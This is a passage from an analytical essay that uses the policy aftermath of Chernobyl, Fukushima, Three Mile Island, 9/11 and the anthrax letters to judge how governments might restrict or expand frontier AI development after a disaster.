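Researchers disagree about the effect of the smaller accident, Three Mile Island. Csereklyei reports that a study by Fuhrmann found that it significantly affected construction, as Chernobyl did. Her own results show strong "lock-in", meaning that countries with a nuclear industry tended to keep expanding it. The United States and China have invested heavily in AI, so lock-in is a reason to expect a weaker or shorter reaction from them than from countries with no frontier developers.

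### Competing industries

Chernobyl gave coal, oil and gas companies a political opportunity. Makarin and colleagues tracked campaign donations from 381 American fossil-fuel companies between 1979 and 2014. These donations rose by about 40% relative to other companies' in the 1986 election cycle and stayed nearly 50% higher over the following decade, although both estimates are only weakly statistically significant. The increase faded in the 2000s, but donations jumped again after the 2011 Fukushima accident.

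Donations from fossil-fuel companies also seem to have influenced votes in Congress more after Chernobyl. Before the accident, members who received more from these companies did not cast fewer pro-nuclear votes. Afterwards, the same member cast more anti-nuclear votes when donations were larger, mainly in close votes and on bills that directly affected nuclear investment. This pattern does not prove that donations changed votes, because companies may have given more to politicians who were already turning against nuclear power.

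Newspapers that depended more on fossil-fuel advertising published more anti-nuclear articles in the months after the accident, even though fossil-fuel companies did not buy more advertisements.

The British evidence allows a cleaner comparison, because miners' unions openly sponsored some Labour members of Parliament (MPs) and other unions sponsored some of their colleagues. The miners' MPs gave many more anti-nuclear speeches after Chernobyl, mostly from 1987 onwards, while the others did not. The miners' MPs did not start speaking more about health or clean air, so a general concern for safety is a less likely explanation. But Parliament rarely voted on nuclear power, so the study cannot connect the speeches to policy.

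These industries helped keep the issue alive long after news coverage faded. A limit on AI development would need similar allies, and it is less clear who they would be. Coal and gas could replace nuclear electricity, whereas no rival industry sells a full substitute for frontier models. Labour unions, publishers and companies with weaker models might gain from a limit, but many of the largest businesses are AI customers and would lose from it.

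Because construction of new reactors slowed, democracies kept old ones running past their planned retirement dates, and after Chernobyl their reactors aged by almost four years relative to those in other countries. Older designs have more accidents. A ban on training new AI models could likewise leave hospitals and power companies relying on older models with known faults, unless developers could still repair them.

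### Many observations, few disasters

The nuclear data contain more than 2,000 combinations of country and year, but Chernobyl is a single event. Adding countries makes the estimate of what followed the accident more precise, but does not show whether the reaction came from the fallout, the Soviet government's initial secrecy, the long-standing public dread of radiation, or the availability of coal. An AI disaster would share some of these features and lack others, and the data can't be used to estimate how much each one mattered.

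Governments also have different opportunities to slow nuclear power and AI. American regulators take six or seven years to approve a nuclear plant, which then stands in one place for decades, so opponents have many chances to delay it. A developer can train an AI model in months, in a data centre that can also do other work. An AI slowdown is therefore harder to sustain through local protest and routine permits. A government that controlled the supply of advanced chips might find a slowdown easier to sustain, because it could stop many projects at once.

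## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Fukushima

Averages across many countries hide how differently governments responded to the same accident. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Germany shut down its oldest reactors within days and closed its last one in 2023. Britain kept planning new reactors, while China paused approvals of new reactors for 19 months.

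As after Chernobyl, governments could restrict the building of new reactors, the use of existing ones, or both.

### Germany's exit from nuclear power

Germans had argued about nuclear power for forty years before Fukushima. In 1975, 28,000 protesters occupied the construction site of a nuclear plant at Wyhl and stopped the project, according to Clean Energy Wire's *The history behind Germany's nuclear phase-out* (2021). About 200,000 people demonstrated in Hannover and Bonn after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and the movement helped found the Green Party in 1980. Chernobyl frightened the country again in 1986, and no new commercial reactor opened after 1989.

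The Greens entered the national government in 1998 as junior partner to the Social Democrats, with only 6.7% of the vote. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Germany*, they threatened to cut short the utilities' operating licences without compensation, and the two sides reached a compromise in June 2000. The compromise became law in April 2002. It banned new plants and set no fixed end date for existing ones, but gave each an allowance of electricity to produce before it had to close, equivalent to an average life of 32 years. Under this plan, the last plant would have closed in about 2022 according to Clean Energy Wire, or in 2021 according to the broadcaster DW.

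The World Nuclear Association, an industry group, thought the utilities had done well. In its view, the deal let the government save face and secured many more years of operation for the utilities' plants.

Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats (CDU) had promised to undo the agreement. They won the 2009 election with the Free Democrats (FDP), and in December 2010 the coalition extended the lives of seven reactors by eight years and of the other ten by 14 years, but kept the ban on new construction. Merkel's government called nuclear power a "bridging technology" on the way to renewable energy, according to *The nuclear phase-out in Germany*, an official history by BASE, the federal office for nuclear waste.

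The extension was three months old when the tsunami hit Fukushima. On 14 and 15 March 2011 the government suspended it for three months, ordered a safety review of every plant, and took the seven oldest reactors offline for the same period. An eighth, Krümmel, was already out of service. An ethics commission then advised that the country could give up nuclear power within a decade. On 30 June more than 80% of the members of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, voted to do so, and the Left Party objected only because it wanted a faster exit. The law, which took effect in August, permanently closed the eight idle reactors and required the other nine to close no later than 2022.

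The law then stayed in force for more than a decade. Utilities closed reactors in 2015, 2017 and 2019, and three more at the end of 2021. After Russia invaded Ukraine and gas became scarce, the Bundestag let the last three run past their deadline, but only without new fuel and only until 15 April 2023, when they closed.

Acting so quickly had legal consequences in Germany, where courts later ruled that the order to stop one utility's reactors during the moratorium was unlawful. In 2021 the government also agreed to pay the nuclear utilities about €2.4 billion for investments and output lost through the phaseout. An AI company that had to abandon an expensive training run would probably sue too, and a government that expected to lose might choose a narrower restriction.

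### What Fukushima caused and what it restored

Germany's 2011 law cut eight to 14 years from the life each reactor had been allowed the day before the accident. It changed much less relative to the 2002 law, because it reinstated the old electricity allowances and set about the same final deadline. Seven of the eight reactors that closed at once had started operating by 1980, so a 32-year life would have ended by about 2012 anyway, although the exact dates depended on how much electricity each plant had produced.

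How much Fukushima changed German policy therefore depends on what would have happened to the extension without the accident. About 40,000 people had protested against it in Berlin, and a later government of Social Democrats and Greens might have repealed it. But Merkel stayed in office until 2021, and without the accident she had little reason to change her mind. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Understanding the German Nuclear Exit* denies that the exit was a knee-jerk reaction and calls it the culmination of a fifty-year democratic process. The foundation is affiliated with the Greens, who have an obvious interest in that version. The long process explains well why Germany had a plan, but not why a conservative government that had just abandoned the plan returned to it in three days.

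A state election explains some of the hurry. Baden-Württemberg, which the CDU had governed for 58 years, was to vote on 27 March, and polls taken before the moratorium showed that the party could lose. Both opposition parties dismissed the moratorium as an electoral trick, according to Global Issues' *Japan Atomic Woes Trigger Policy Review in Germany* (2011).

If it was a trick, it didn't work. World Nuclear News' *Greens take reins in German state* (2011) reports that the Greens doubled their share to 24.2% and the Social Democrats won 23.1%. Together they had enough to form Germany's first Green-led state government. OSW's *The elections to the regional parliaments as a measure of changes* (2011) cites an election-day survey suggesting that 87,000 former CDU voters and 61,000 former FDP voters had moved to the Greens. The state had also spent months in a bitter dispute over a railway project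 in Stuttgart, so nuclear power wasn't the only issue. In other states that voted in 2011, the accident hardly changed who governed.

Street protest probably mattered less to the timing, because the government announced the moratorium three days after the Fukushima accident, before most of the protesters could have marched. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) attributes the moratorium to pressure from an estimated 250,000 people who demonstrated in the days and weeks after the accident. But the government was more likely reacting to the protests and votes it expected, after decades of experience with the anti-nuclear movement.

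The accident's most lasting effect was on the CDU. BASE attributes the 2002 law's weakness to the lack of a lasting political consensus behind it, and its timetable survived only until its main opponents had a majority. By contrast, the 2011 law had the support of the party most likely to repeal it. An AI restriction that one American party passed over the other's opposition would resemble the 2002 law. If a Republican president adopted a restriction after years of opposing one, it would be harder to undo, because he would have to repudiate his own decision.

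### What the German phaseout cost

Jarvis and colleagues estimated what would have happened if Germany had kept the reactors running. They trained a machine learning model to predict how much each German power plant would produce in a given hour, using hourly data from 2010 to 2017 that included demand, weather, fuel prices and the characteristics of each plant. They then ran the model again as if the closed reactors were still operating at about 80% of capacity, and compared the results.

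On data not used to fit it, the model accounted for 61% of the variation in plants' hourly output and 93% of the variation in their annual output. It estimated that the phaseout removed 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal replaced about half of this, and imports and gas replaced most of the rest. Wholesale electricity prices rose by only 3.9%.

Air pollution was a much larger cost. Using published estimates of the damage from coal plants' emissions, the researchers calculated that the extra pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. They put the total cost at $12.2 billion a year:

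| Annual cost or benefit | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Deaths from air pollution | $8.7 billion |
| Illness from air pollution | $0.2 billion |
| Carbon emissions, at $50 a tonne | $1.8 billion |
| Higher operating costs and imports | $1.6 billion |
| Benefit from less nuclear waste and accident risk | $0.2 billion |

The total depends heavily on how the researchers valued and measured deaths. They valued a life at $7.9 million, and using $3 million instead would cut the total to $6.4 billion. When they estimated pollution using data from nearby monitoring stations instead of reported emissions, the cost of deaths fell from $8.7 billion to $4.3 billion. The peer-reviewed version, *The private and external costs of Germany’s nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis 2022), puts the total at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, which is the better estimate to use.

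The cost estimate is compatible with the claim by some defenders of the German policy that coal did not replace the lost nuclear output. RenewEconomy's *The myth of the dark side of Germany’s Energiewende* argues, with data to 2014, that renewable electricity grew enough to replace it. But the same wind and solar farms could have replaced coal if the reactors had stayed open, as Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power* explains. A better objection is that the phaseout itself encouraged Germany to build more renewables. Jarvis and colleagues tested a generous version of this objection and still estimated a cost of $10.4 billion.

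Mark Delucchi, a researcher at Berkeley, told Grist that the study's question was too narrow. He said everyone already knew that coal probably did more harm than nuclear power, and that the important question was how much nuclear energy the world should have in the long run. *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2020) accepts that the assumptions are open to criticism but considers the gap between costs and benefits too large for different assumptions to close.

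Fukushima also may not have caused the whole cost. The estimate compares the phaseout with keeping the reactors open. If a later government would have restored the 2002 law anyway, part of the cost was due to that law.

Even so, the expensive phaseout kept its support. By the researchers' rough calculation, it would have had to prevent a one-in-three chance of a Fukushima-sized accident in Germany over 21 years to break even. Yet they cite a 2015 survey in which 81% of residents favoured it. The Toulouse economists suggest this is because the meltdown happened in one place, at one time and on camera, while the deaths from coal smoke were scattered and anonymous. Much of the harm from an AI moratorium would also be scattered, such as the harm from a drug arriving two years late, and voters might tolerate that for a long time. But companies that lost revenue would be easy to identify, and they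 would complain at once.

Germany's nuclear closures cut profits at nuclear plants by $1.6 billion a year, but the four companies that owned the plants also owned coal and gas plants, whose profits rose. A technology company with a large advertising or software business could similarly absorb a halt to frontier AI development, but the halt could put a company out of business if it sells little except access to its own models.

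### How long opinions lasted

Surveys in Germany suggest that fear faded sooner than support for the nuclear phaseout. Worry about the environment rose after Fukushima and eased once the government had acted, but majorities continued to favour the phaseout. Clean Energy Wire still described this majority as consistent in 2021. In 2020 the Toulouse School of Economics put current support at 81%, but this appears to be the 2015 figure repeated, so it isn't evidence that support had held steady.

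Public opinion shifted toward nuclear power during the energy crisis of 2022. By the time Germany closed its last reactors, polls showed that more Germans opposed the closure than supported it. In 2022 and 2023, when fuel had become expensive, Japanese newspaper polls also began to show majorities for restarting reactors. In both countries the change came more than ten years after the Fukushima accident and followed a shock to energy supplies, which suggests that opposition might have lasted longer without the shock.

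An AI restriction might not last ten years. War or a competitor's breakthrough could make it look like a disadvantage within months, and few people have grown up fearing AI the way many Germans grew up fearing radiation.

### Japan's long shutdown

Japan suffered the accident and closed more capacity than Germany did, but it never passed a law to end nuclear power. Japanese reactors must stop for inspection roughly every 13 months, and after Fukushima, local opposition and new safety checks kept them from restarting. The last one went offline in May 2012. Two reactors ran from July 2012 to September 2013, and then none ran for almost two years.

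Japan's government announced in September 2012 that it aimed to end nuclear power in the 2030s. It lost an election that December. In 2014, less than two years after the announcement, its successor dropped the goal and restored nuclear power to the national energy plan.

The practical restriction lasted much longer because the regulator changed. The old safety agency had belonged to the same ministry that promoted nuclear power. In 2012 an independent Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced that agency, and in 2013 the new authority issued stricter standards for withstanding earthquakes, tsunamis and loss of power. To restart a reactor, companies had to rebuild parts of the plant, apply for approval and persuade the local governor to agree. Some residents also won court orders that stopped reactors the authority had approved. The first reactor to pass under the new standards restarted in August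 2015. By early 2026 about fifteen were back in service, out of a fleet that once had more than fifty.

Japan's national policy now openly favours nuclear power. A 2023 law lets reactors run beyond 60 years by not counting the time they spent shut down, and the 2025 energy plan dropped an earlier promise to reduce dependence on nuclear power as far as possible.

Japan's nuclear shutdown raised electricity prices. Jarvis and colleagues cite a study by Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, which found that the higher prices led households to use less energy, and that more people died in very cold weather as a result.

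AI licensing could cause a similar delay if the regulator did not yet have standards. But Japan's rules already forced every reactor to stop within about a year, whereas an AI company can keep a model running indefinitely. A new law would first have to require AI companies to get permission.

### Other governments after Fukushima

The table compares nine governments' responses. "Strongest restriction" includes laws that took years to pass.

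| Country | First action | Strongest restriction | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Three-month halt to the oldest reactors | Closure of every reactor by fixed dates | All closed, with no plan to reopen or replace them |
| Japan | Safety checks, which delayed restarts | No reactor running from September 2013 to August 2015 | About fifteen reactors back in service; policy favours more |
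| Italy | One-year halt to plans for new plants | 2011 referendum against building any | No plants; the government wants a law to allow new ones |
| Switzerland | Approvals for new reactors suspended | Ban on new reactors since 2018 | Four reactors running; the government has proposed lifting the ban |
| Belgium | Governing parties reaffirmed a closure law of 2003 | Closure of five of seven reactors | Law repealed in 2025; two reactors due to run until 2035 |
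| Taiwan | Safety review, then a decision not to extend reactor lives | End of all nuclear generation in May 2025 | None running; restart of one plant under review |
| France | Safety tests | 2015 target to cut nuclear power's share from 75% to 50% | Target abandoned; six new reactors planned |
| Britain | Safety review | None beyond safety improvements | Two large plants under construction |
| China | Approvals for new reactors suspended | The same pause, until October 2012 | About thirty reactors under construction |

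Apart from Germany, every government that adopted a strong restriction has reversed it or taken steps to do so. Some reversals came late, and they do not recover the nuclear capacity lost in the meantime. Italy has had no nuclear electricity since it closed its plants after Chernobyl, and even if it passed a new nuclear law this year, it would not have a working reactor until well into the 2030s.

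Swiss voters treated new and existing reactors differently. In 2016 they rejected a proposal to close existing plants by fixed dates. Six months later they approved a law that banned new ones but let the old ones run for as long as they were safe. The ban didn't take away electricity that people were already using. Halting frontier AI development would likewise be politically easier than shutting down a popular chatbot. But the Swiss ban did little harm to the industry because no utility was close to building a reactor in 2017. A halt would hurt AI companies more because they compete mainly by training new models.

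China's pause came closest to a moratorium on development, since it stopped new approvals while existing reactors kept running. It ended after the government reviewed the plants' safety and wrote a new safety plan. Officials then approved new projects more slowly than before and kept them on the coast, away from inland rivers. Beijing took no more than a week to halt approvals in an industry it considered strategic, but it did not intend to give the industry up. It could well respond to an AI disaster in a similar way.

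### American reactors and Three Mile Island

The thirty-year gap in American reactor construction after Three Mile Island looks like the strongest case of an accident halting the construction of a technology. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Double Symbolism of the Three Mile Island Restart* treats the accident as the point when the country began to turn away from nuclear energy, and attributes dozens of cancelled orders and a wave of costly regulation to it.

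Koomey and Nate Hultman report in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* that American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the accident. Utilities placed the last order in 1978 and later cancelled every order made after 1973. Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculate that 40% of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before Three Mile Island.

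Utilities ordered reactors in the 1960s because they expected electricity demand to keep growing at about 7% a year. After the oil shock of 1973, growth fell to roughly 3%. Utilities normally keep 15% to 20% more capacity than they need at peak times, and by 1975 they had 35% more. Interest rates then rose to about 20% around 1980, which was ruinous for projects that had to borrow for years before earning anything. Builders had also started many reactors with as little as 10% of the design complete. A 1978 federal law opened the power market to independent producers, so investors increasingly bore the risk of cost overruns that customers had once paid for.

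Three Mile Island did make matters worse. It led to new safety rules that raised costs and caused delays at plants already under construction. Reactors begun in 1973 and 1974 took especially long to finish, and Koomey suggests they may have been just far enough along for the changes to be difficult. The accident also damaged the industry's credibility, because companies had assured the public that it couldn't happen. But France, Germany and Britain also had rising costs and delays without an accident of their own.

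Koomey and Hultman conclude that the other causes mattered more for new orders than the accident did. Their evidence is persuasive about the late 1970s, since an accident can't explain cancellations that came before it, but weaker about later decades. Demand and interest rates eventually recovered, and stricter rules might then have kept utilities from ordering again. Koomey doubts that anyone will ever separate the causes precisely.

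The accident had little lasting effect on the use of reactors, even at Three Mile Island. The undamaged reactor next to the one that melted down restarted in 1985 and ran until 2019, according to Physics Today's *Why did the Three Mile Island Unit 1 reactor close*. In 2024, its owner announced plans to restart it and sell the electricity to Microsoft. Stricter supervision of the industry lasted until a Republican Congress attacked it in the 1990s, according to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*.

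An AI disaster during an investment boom would slow the industry less easily than Three Mile Island did. Modest new rules could stop projects that were barely worth funding if investors were already worried about returns, but might only make training more expensive if investors were still eager. A forecaster who treated the thirty-year gap in American reactor construction as the normal effect of an accident would badly overestimate the reaction.

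### What predicted a lasting reaction

Besides protesting, the German anti-nuclear movement founded a party that could enter governments and take votes from the CDU, and it had spent decades learning to block plants in court. Taiwan's movement had a similar ally in the Democratic Progressive Party, which won the 2016 election and then passed the law to end nuclear power. In China, where independent opposition could not organise, the pause was short.

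In Japan, by contrast, tens of thousands of people marched against nuclear power in 2012, in some of the country's largest demonstrations for decades. But they had no party of their own, and voters returned the most pro-nuclear major party to power that December. Local governors and courts did more than the national movement to keep reactors closed. Groups that want to limit frontier AI development already exist, but their influence would depend heavily on whether they could decide elections or stop a project by legal means.

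Germany could agree on a complete nuclear phaseout in under four months because its legislators could return to the electricity allowances in a 2002 law. Belgium also had a phaseout law, with closure dates already set, but did much less with it. When gas became scarce in 2022, the Belgian government decided to run two reactors for ten more years, while Germany extended its last three by less than four months. Switzerland had no phaseout law in 2011 and took until 2017 to adopt its ban, but still had the ban in 2026. An AI moratorium that passed quickly because a draft was ready might therefore still be short-lived.

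The availability of substitutes explains governments' reactions less well than the other conditions, although it seems the most obvious one. Germany could avoid power shortages by burning more coal, importing electricity and building wind farms. Japan had far fewer options, with little fuel of its own and no power lines to other countries, yet it ran without nuclear power for nearly two years by importing gas and saving electricity. Taiwan, which is almost as dependent on imported fuel, closed its last reactor in 2025. Britain had gas, wind and connections to its neighbours but still chose to build reactors.

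The availability of substitutes seems to affect how long a government can sustain a restriction more than whether it imposes one. Japan and Taiwan both began to return to nuclear power when imported fuel looked expensive or insecure. The nearest substitute for a new frontier AI model is the previous one. Most businesses could manage with it for a year or two, which makes a halt to development easier to sustain than a halt to deployment. But an army or intelligence agency that believed a foreign rival was still training better models would not accept the previous one for long.

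## Aviation and biodefence after the attacks of 2001

The nuclear disasters were accidents, so governments mainly had to decide whether the technology was safe enough to keep. If someone deliberately used an AI model to kill people, governments would also have an attacker to pursue. The United States faced two deliberate attacks in the autumn of 2001. On 11 September, hijackers seized four airliners, crashed three into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon, and killed nearly 3,000 people. In the following weeks, somebody posted anthrax spores to journalists and senators.

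Airliners and anthrax cultures both had legitimate uses, and the US government kept supporting those uses after the attacks. It introduced new checks on people with access to them and spent far more on security. If governments followed the same pattern after AI misuse, they would change who could use frontier models but still allow developers to train new ones.

### Treating an issue as a security threat

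Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the best-known account of such reactions in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In the process they called securitization, a political leader presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, such as a state or an economy, and claims that only urgent and extraordinary measures can deal with it. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that the theory covers environmental, economic, societal and political threats as well as military ones.

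Buzan and his co-authors described the leader's claim as a speech act, a statement that does something by being spoken. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* quotes their comparison with "betting, giving a promise, naming a ship". The claim succeeds only if its audience accepts it, and critics think the theory doesn't adequately explain why an audience would, according to E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security*. Acceptance was hardly in doubt in 2001, when only one senator voted against the Patriot Act. Congress might be harder to persuade after an AI attack whose cause was disputed.

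Securitization shifts decisions to the president and the security agencies. An aviation rule would normally go through months or years of consultation, in which airlines could object to the cost. After an attack, the government can act within weeks, partly because a legislator who asks for more time risks being blamed for the next attack. But securitization theory does not predict what the government will act against. American leaders in 2001 identified terrorists as the threat and treated airlines as fellow victims. After an AI attack, leaders could blame a terrorist group or a foreign government, and either choice would give them a reason to continue American frontier AI development.

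### Ten weeks of emergency laws

About an hour after the first crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered every civil aircraft in American airspace to land. Commercial flights began to resume on 13 September. Xu, Holguin-Veras and Bhat cite an estimate that airlines lost $1 billion to $2 billion in sales in the first week.

Congress gave the airlines financial help before it imposed new regulations on them. On 22 September, President George W. Bush signed a law that gave airlines $5 billion in cash and offered up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. The law also limited their liability for the attacks to the amount of their insurance and set up a public fund to compensate victims.

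Bush signed the Patriot Act on 26 October. It widened the government's powers to intercept communications and demand business records, and restricted who could handle dangerous pathogens. On 19 November, 69 days after the hijackings, he signed the Aviation and Transportation Security Act, which created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and put the federal government in charge of airport screening.

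A larger reorganisation took another year. The Homeland Security Act of 25 November 2002 created a department with 180,000 staff from 22 federal organisations, according to *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*.

### Who bore the burden

*The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2007) reports that about 16,200 private screeners worked at American airports before the attacks, and that airports screened only 5% of checked bags. By the end of 2002 the TSA had hired 56,000 screeners, and machines were checking more than 90% of bags for explosives. Airlines told passengers to arrive up to two hours before a domestic flight. Congress also added a security tax of $2.50 for each flight a passenger boarded, up to $5 in each direction.

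Airlines had to install reinforced cockpit doors by 2003. Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, estimate that each door cost $30,000 to $50,000, and that the total cost to airlines was $300 million to $500 million over ten years, including extra fuel. This total is much smaller than the $15 billion in the rescue law.

Congress did not limit the number, size or speed of the aircraft that companies could build, and the November law extended the cap on liability to aircraft manufacturers. But within about a week of the attacks, Boeing announced that it would cut up to 30,000 jobs because it expected airlines to buy fewer planes. An AI developer could similarly lose business if its customers bought less after a disaster.

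### What lasted for 25 years

| Measure | Began | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding of civil flights | 11 September 2001 | Commercial flights resumed from 13 September |
| Patriot Act power to demand business records | October 2001 | Congress narrowed it in 2015 and let the expanded power lapse in March 2020 |
| Shoe removal at checkpoints | After an attempted shoe bombing in December 2001 | The TSA ended the general rule in July 2025 |
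| Federal control of passenger screening | 2002 | Still in place |
| Screening of all checked bags | End of 2002 | Still in place |
| Reinforced cockpit doors | 2003 | Still in place |

The grounding was the most drastic of these measures and by far the shortest. It cost the whole industry money every hour, and it was never meant to be permanent. The measures that lasted let flights continue and spread the burden across hundreds of millions of passengers, who each lost a little time. An AI moratorium would resemble the grounding more than the baggage checks, because a few companies would bear most of the cost.

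Some later theorists of securitization, often grouped as the Paris School, pay more attention to the surveillance technologies and bureaucratic practices that make security part of ordinary administration. The TSA fits their account well, because travellers treated its rules as a normal part of flying long after the sense of emergency had faded.

Relaxing even a minor rule could be difficult. In 2013 the TSA announced that it would allow small folding knives on board, then abandoned the plan after flight attendants and other groups objected. An official who lifts a restriction can expect blame if an attack follows, but gets little credit for shorter queues. The rule that passengers remove their shoes lasted more than 23 years, although no shoe bombing succeeded in that time. When the government dropped the rule, it said that screening technology had improved.

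### Costs, benefits and the replies

A security measure can also last even if its benefits don't justify its cost. Stewart and Mueller asked how often terrorists would have to attempt another 11 September for three measures to break even. A measure breaks even when its yearly cost equals the expected number of attacks a year, times the loss from one attack, times the share of the risk the measure removes. They assumed a loss of $50 billion per attack.

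| Measure | Yearly cost | Further reduction in risk | Attacks needed to justify the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air marshals, armed officers who fly undercover | $1.2 billion | 1% | 2.4 a year |
| Training and arming pilots | $22 million | 2% | About one every 50 years |
| A second barrier that blocks the way while the cockpit door is open | $13.5 million | 5% | About one every 200 years |

For air marshals, dividing the annual cost of $1.2 billion by 1% of the $50 billion loss from an attack gives a break-even point of 2.4 attacks a year. The marshals reduce the risk by only 1% because they are on few flights and because, by Stewart and Mueller's estimate, the other defences would already stop 93% of attempts. Even the 1% is rounded up from 0.6%, which would raise the break-even point to four attacks a year. In an earlier study, Stewart and Mueller found reinforced cockpit doors very cost-effective.

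The figures rest heavily on judgement. Stewart and Mueller assume, for instance, that each of 11 checks before boarding has a 10% chance of stopping a hijacker, and that the checks work independently. They concede that both assumptions may be wrong, and that terrorists may adapt to new defences. *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011) contributed to a long-running dispute among risk analysts over whether attack probabilities make sense when the attacker can respond.

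Hot Air's *How do we know if security measures work against terrorists?* (2014) argues that security works mainly by deterrence, which leaves few attempts to count, and that the public has almost no tolerance for terrorism, however small the risk. The point about deterrence is fair, but it cannot justify any particular level of spending. According to the Cato Institute's *Are We Safe Enough?*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, criticised the TSA in 2017 for being unable to measure how far its defences deterred attacks.

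Doubts about the inputs matter less for the ranking of barriers above marshals. Marshals cost almost ninety times as much as the barriers and, on these estimates, remove a fifth as much risk, so the inputs would have to be badly wrong to reverse the order. Yet the government kept funding marshals, and the FAA did not require second barriers on newly built airliners until 2023. Political support for a measure evidently depends little on its measured benefit.

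In *The Terrorism Delusion*, Mueller and Stewart recall that officials expected dozens more attacks after 11 September. When those attacks did not come, defenders of the new measures could credit the measures. Supporters of an AI restriction could make the same claim after a year without another disaster.

### The cost of inconvenience

Blalock and colleagues measured how baggage screening affected air travel. Airports introduced it at different times in 2002, so they compared changes in passenger numbers at airports that had started screening with changes at airports that had not. They used connecting passengers as a check, because people changing planes do not go through screening again. If a local slump, rather than screening, had reduced travel, connecting traffic should have fallen too.

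Screening reduced the number of passengers starting their journeys by about 6%, and by about 9% at the fifty busiest airports. On trips under 500 miles from those busy airports, where driving is a realistic alternative, the number fell by about 16%. The number of connecting passengers showed no detectable fall. Federal control of passenger screening also had little effect on passenger numbers, possibly because better staffing offset the stricter checks.

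The researchers roughly calculated that in the last quarter of 2002 the lost trips cost airlines $1.1 billion and the switch to driving caused about 129 road deaths. Both figures are probably too high because they apply the full 6% fall to all passengers, although many airports only began screening at the end of December. The data end in 2003, too early to show how long people stayed away. IATA's *The Impact of the 9/11 Terrorist Attacks* (2006), a briefing by the airlines' trade association, describes other studies that found a lasting reduction in air travel from the attacks and the security that followed.

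Identity checks on AI users could have a similar side effect. Some people would switch from supervised models to ones that anyone can download and run without a check, just as some travellers switched from flying to driving, which is more dangerous. The checks would then reduce use of the companies' products by more than they reduced the risk.

### The anthrax letters

The anthrax letters made 22 people ill and killed five, according to GAO's *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories*. That toll is below California's threshold for catastrophic AI risk, but the government reacted strongly. It spent about $60 billion on biodefence in the years that followed, according to the Combating Terrorism Center. The budget for biodefence research at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases rose from $200 million in 2001 to an average of about $1.6 billion a year.

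Much of the work needed high-containment laboratories, where researchers handle dangerous pathogens behind several layers of protection. A 2007 GAO count found 15 laboratories at the highest safety level, including at least one still in planning, up from five before the attacks. The Scientist's *Centralize biolab oversight* reports that the government's register listed 1,362 laboratories one level below by 2008. This expansion began in the 1990s, according to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013), and the letters accelerated it.

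At the same time, the government tightened access to dangerous pathogens and toxins. Congress had ordered a list of these "select agents" in 1996, with rules for transferring them. The Patriot Act then limited who could have access to them, and a 2002 law further strengthened oversight, as *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* recounts. These controls have lasted, and the list still held 66 agents and toxins in March 2017, according to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories*.

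In August 2008 the FBI alleged that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's infectious disease institute, had carried out the anthrax attacks alone. He had killed himself days earlier, so the case never went to trial. A National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker worked inside the biodefence programme. After the attacks, the government gave many more people the same kind of access.

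The finding did not reverse the expansion. It came seven years after the letters, when the new laboratories already had staff, budgets and a public purpose. The Army institute suspended most of its research in 2009 to take an inventory of its pathogens, then resumed it. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) warned about insiders and found that no federal agency was responsible for judging the combined risk of all the new laboratories. It recommended a national strategy to keep their number no greater than necessary. If investigators took as long to trace an AI attack to a developer's own employee, the government might already have built its response around foreign terrorists.

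The access rules may have slowed research without reducing the amount done. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) compared publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws. Total output rose, but papers per million dollars of funding fell from 17 to three for anthrax and from 14 to six for Ebola, according to Scientific American's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research*. The laws probably don't explain the whole fall, because a sudden rise in funding usually brings diminishing returns, and money for buildings or vaccine development produces few papers.

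### Would AI misuse bring the same response?

The response to the 2001 attacks suggests that if terrorists used a frontier model in an attack, governments would check users' identities, restrict the most dangerous capabilities to approved customers, and spend heavily on defence. They might order a company to switch off the model for a few days. They would not stop frontier development, because they would blame the attacker and want better models to protect themselves. Companies already respond this way to smaller cases. Anthropic, for example, banned accounts that a Chinese espionage group had used.

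The analogy is strongest on defence spending. The attack led to more research with live pathogens, which scientists needed to develop vaccines and treatments. A government that feared AI-assisted cyberattacks could similarly want the most capable models so that it could find weaknesses before its enemies did. It might fund frontier development itself or move some of it into secret programmes. Misuse could therefore speed up the development that people worried about AI hope a warning shot would stop.

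It is less clear who would be blamed after an AI disaster. After the 2001 attacks, some victims' families sued Boeing over the design of its cockpit doors, and in 2003 a federal judge let their claims go ahead. An AI developer could look more culpable than Boeing, because the hijackers had to learn to fly before they could use the aircraft, whereas a model might supply the knowledge an attacker lacked. If investigators found that someone with no scientific training had made a pathogen by following a model's instructions, many people would see the model as part of the cause.

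A more important difference is that a new AI model may be able to help with attacks that older models could not. A Boeing built in 2002 was no more useful to a hijacker than one built in 1999, so halting production would have left the danger unchanged. Governments therefore have a reason to restrict frontier AI development that did not apply to aircraft production.

### Are model weights more like an aircraft or a pathogen?

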